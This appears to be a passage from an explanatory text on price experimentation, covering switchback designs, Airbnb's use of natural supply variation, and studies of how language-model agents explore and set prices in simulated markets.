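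#### Ways to avoid showing two prices at once

In a switchback experiment, a company changes the treatment for a whole area from one period to the next, so everyone there gets the same treatment at the same time. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) says that DoorDash, Lyft and Airbnb use the design widely because it reduces the bias that arises when customers in two test groups affect each other. Companies can test any feature this way, so its popularity doesn't show how often they test prices. When they do, each price applies in a different period, so demand may change between periods and buyers may wait for the cheaper one.

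A company can also learn from price changes that would have happened anyway. Airbnb mostly has to, because hosts set the prices. Wu and Schmierer (2026), in *Understanding Guest Preferences and Optimizing Two-sided Marketplaces*, explain that hosts learn little from their own bookings, which are infrequent, and that every home is different. Airbnb can pool data from millions of listings, but it can't simply compare periods of low prices with periods of high prices, because hosts charge more when demand is high.

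Wu and Schmierer therefore compare destinations where the supply of homes grew at different speeds for reasons unrelated to demand, such as local rules on short-term rentals. In one destination, supply grew by more than 60% relative to demand, and the average price fell by 13%. In another, it grew much less, and the price rose by 4%. If supply affects bookings only through price, such differences show how guests respond to price.

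Nobody can prove that assumption from the same data, so Airbnb checked the estimates against price experiments. The estimates slightly overstated guests' sensitivity to price compared with the experiments, so the company now scales them down. A later experiment closely matched the corrected figures. Natural variation reduced Airbnb's need for experiments but did not remove it.

*From Confounding to Learning* (2025) examines when a platform can set service fees without deliberately testing them. If supply varies a lot on its own, as in food delivery or ride-hailing, regret is close to zero without any exploration. If supply is stable, as with subscriptions, the platform must add small random changes to its fees. These changes shrink in proportion to t^(−1/4), the same rate as in den Boer and Zwart's rule for spreading out prices. The paper suggests keeping them within preset limits, or replacing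 them with randomized discounts and pilots that the platform announces in advance.

### Language models as sellers

Sellers can now use a large language model, a program trained to generate text, to choose their prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note that software vendors already offer designs for agents that prepare price changes for a person to approve. Most tests of how well such agents explore use simulated markets.

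*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) includes an experiment in which a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, sets the price of a single product with no rivals and a hidden demand curve. The model began with prices between $1.33 and $1.50, then tried some as high as $5, and by period 224 of 300 had settled at $1.82, within 1% of the best price.

By the demand formula, the early prices earned between 56% and 80% of the highest possible profit, and a period at $5 earned almost nothing. The final price earned about 0.1% less than the maximum. The agent explored enough to move off its low starting prices, but a shop that set one price a day would have waited more than seven months for that result.

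Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues studied agents that compete with another seller for buyers who all choose the cheaper offer. In one version, an agent's model receives a summary of its own past profits every 25 periods and assigns a probability to each price on a list. To explain the model's choices, the researchers built a simple algorithm that behaves similarly. The algorithm keeps most of the previous probabilities, shifts some weight to prices that recently did well, and tests only a few prices above its current range.

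This limited search worked well against ordinary bandit rules. Markets of bandit learners took between 100,000 and ten million periods to settle near the competitive price, and the language model made money by undercutting them while they were still testing high prices. Its advantage largely disappeared against rules with full feedback, which settled within 10,000 periods when they faced each other. Testing few higher prices makes sense when the cheapest seller takes every sale, but a seller without a rival that could undercut it might miss a much better price well above its current one.

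Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) also found that underpricing was the main weakness of the language models they tested in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*. Each of the 11 models competed with three rule-based sellers for 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds, choosing a product's features as well as its price. After each sale the model saw the winning offer, but not how much more the customer would have paid. A seller that wins at a low price can learn this only by asking for more next time and risking the loss of that sale.

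The most profitable model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned an average of $2,976, less than a third of what a seller with hindsight could have made. Gemini 3.1 Pro won more customers, 77.9% against 67.8%, but charged them less and earned $2,614. Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm, earned $1,426. That was more than nine of the 21 combinations of model and settings, although the algorithm's only feedback was whether it had won, while the models also received the winning offers. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's profit from $266 to $1,936. It won far more sales, but gave up more profit by underpricing them.

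Ahmed and colleagues also changed the preferences of half the customers partway through, without telling the models. The win rates of GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had risen fastest until then, fell by 19 percentage points on average and didn't recover. The developers of all these models have since released stronger ones, which may do better.

More information doesn't guarantee good exploration. Lee's agents saw every rival's price as well as their own sales and profit, in markets with four sellers. Lee used the cheapest models available, with reasoning set to the minimum. When all four sellers ran GPT-5 nano, prices drifted above $2.05, the level that would have maximized joint profit, and never settled. The sellers earned no more than the competitive level of profit.

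In that market, a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the other three stayed at $2.05 would have raised its profit by about 70%. The agents' short memory may have contributed to the failure. Each agent saw only the last 20 periods, so it had no record of an older test unless it had mentioned the test in its notes, a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each.

There is still little evidence on language models that set prices for real shops, and simulations can't establish how such agents would explore in real shops. When a person must approve each price change, exploration also depends on that person, who may well reject a price that looks unprofitable and is worth charging only for what the seller would learn from it.
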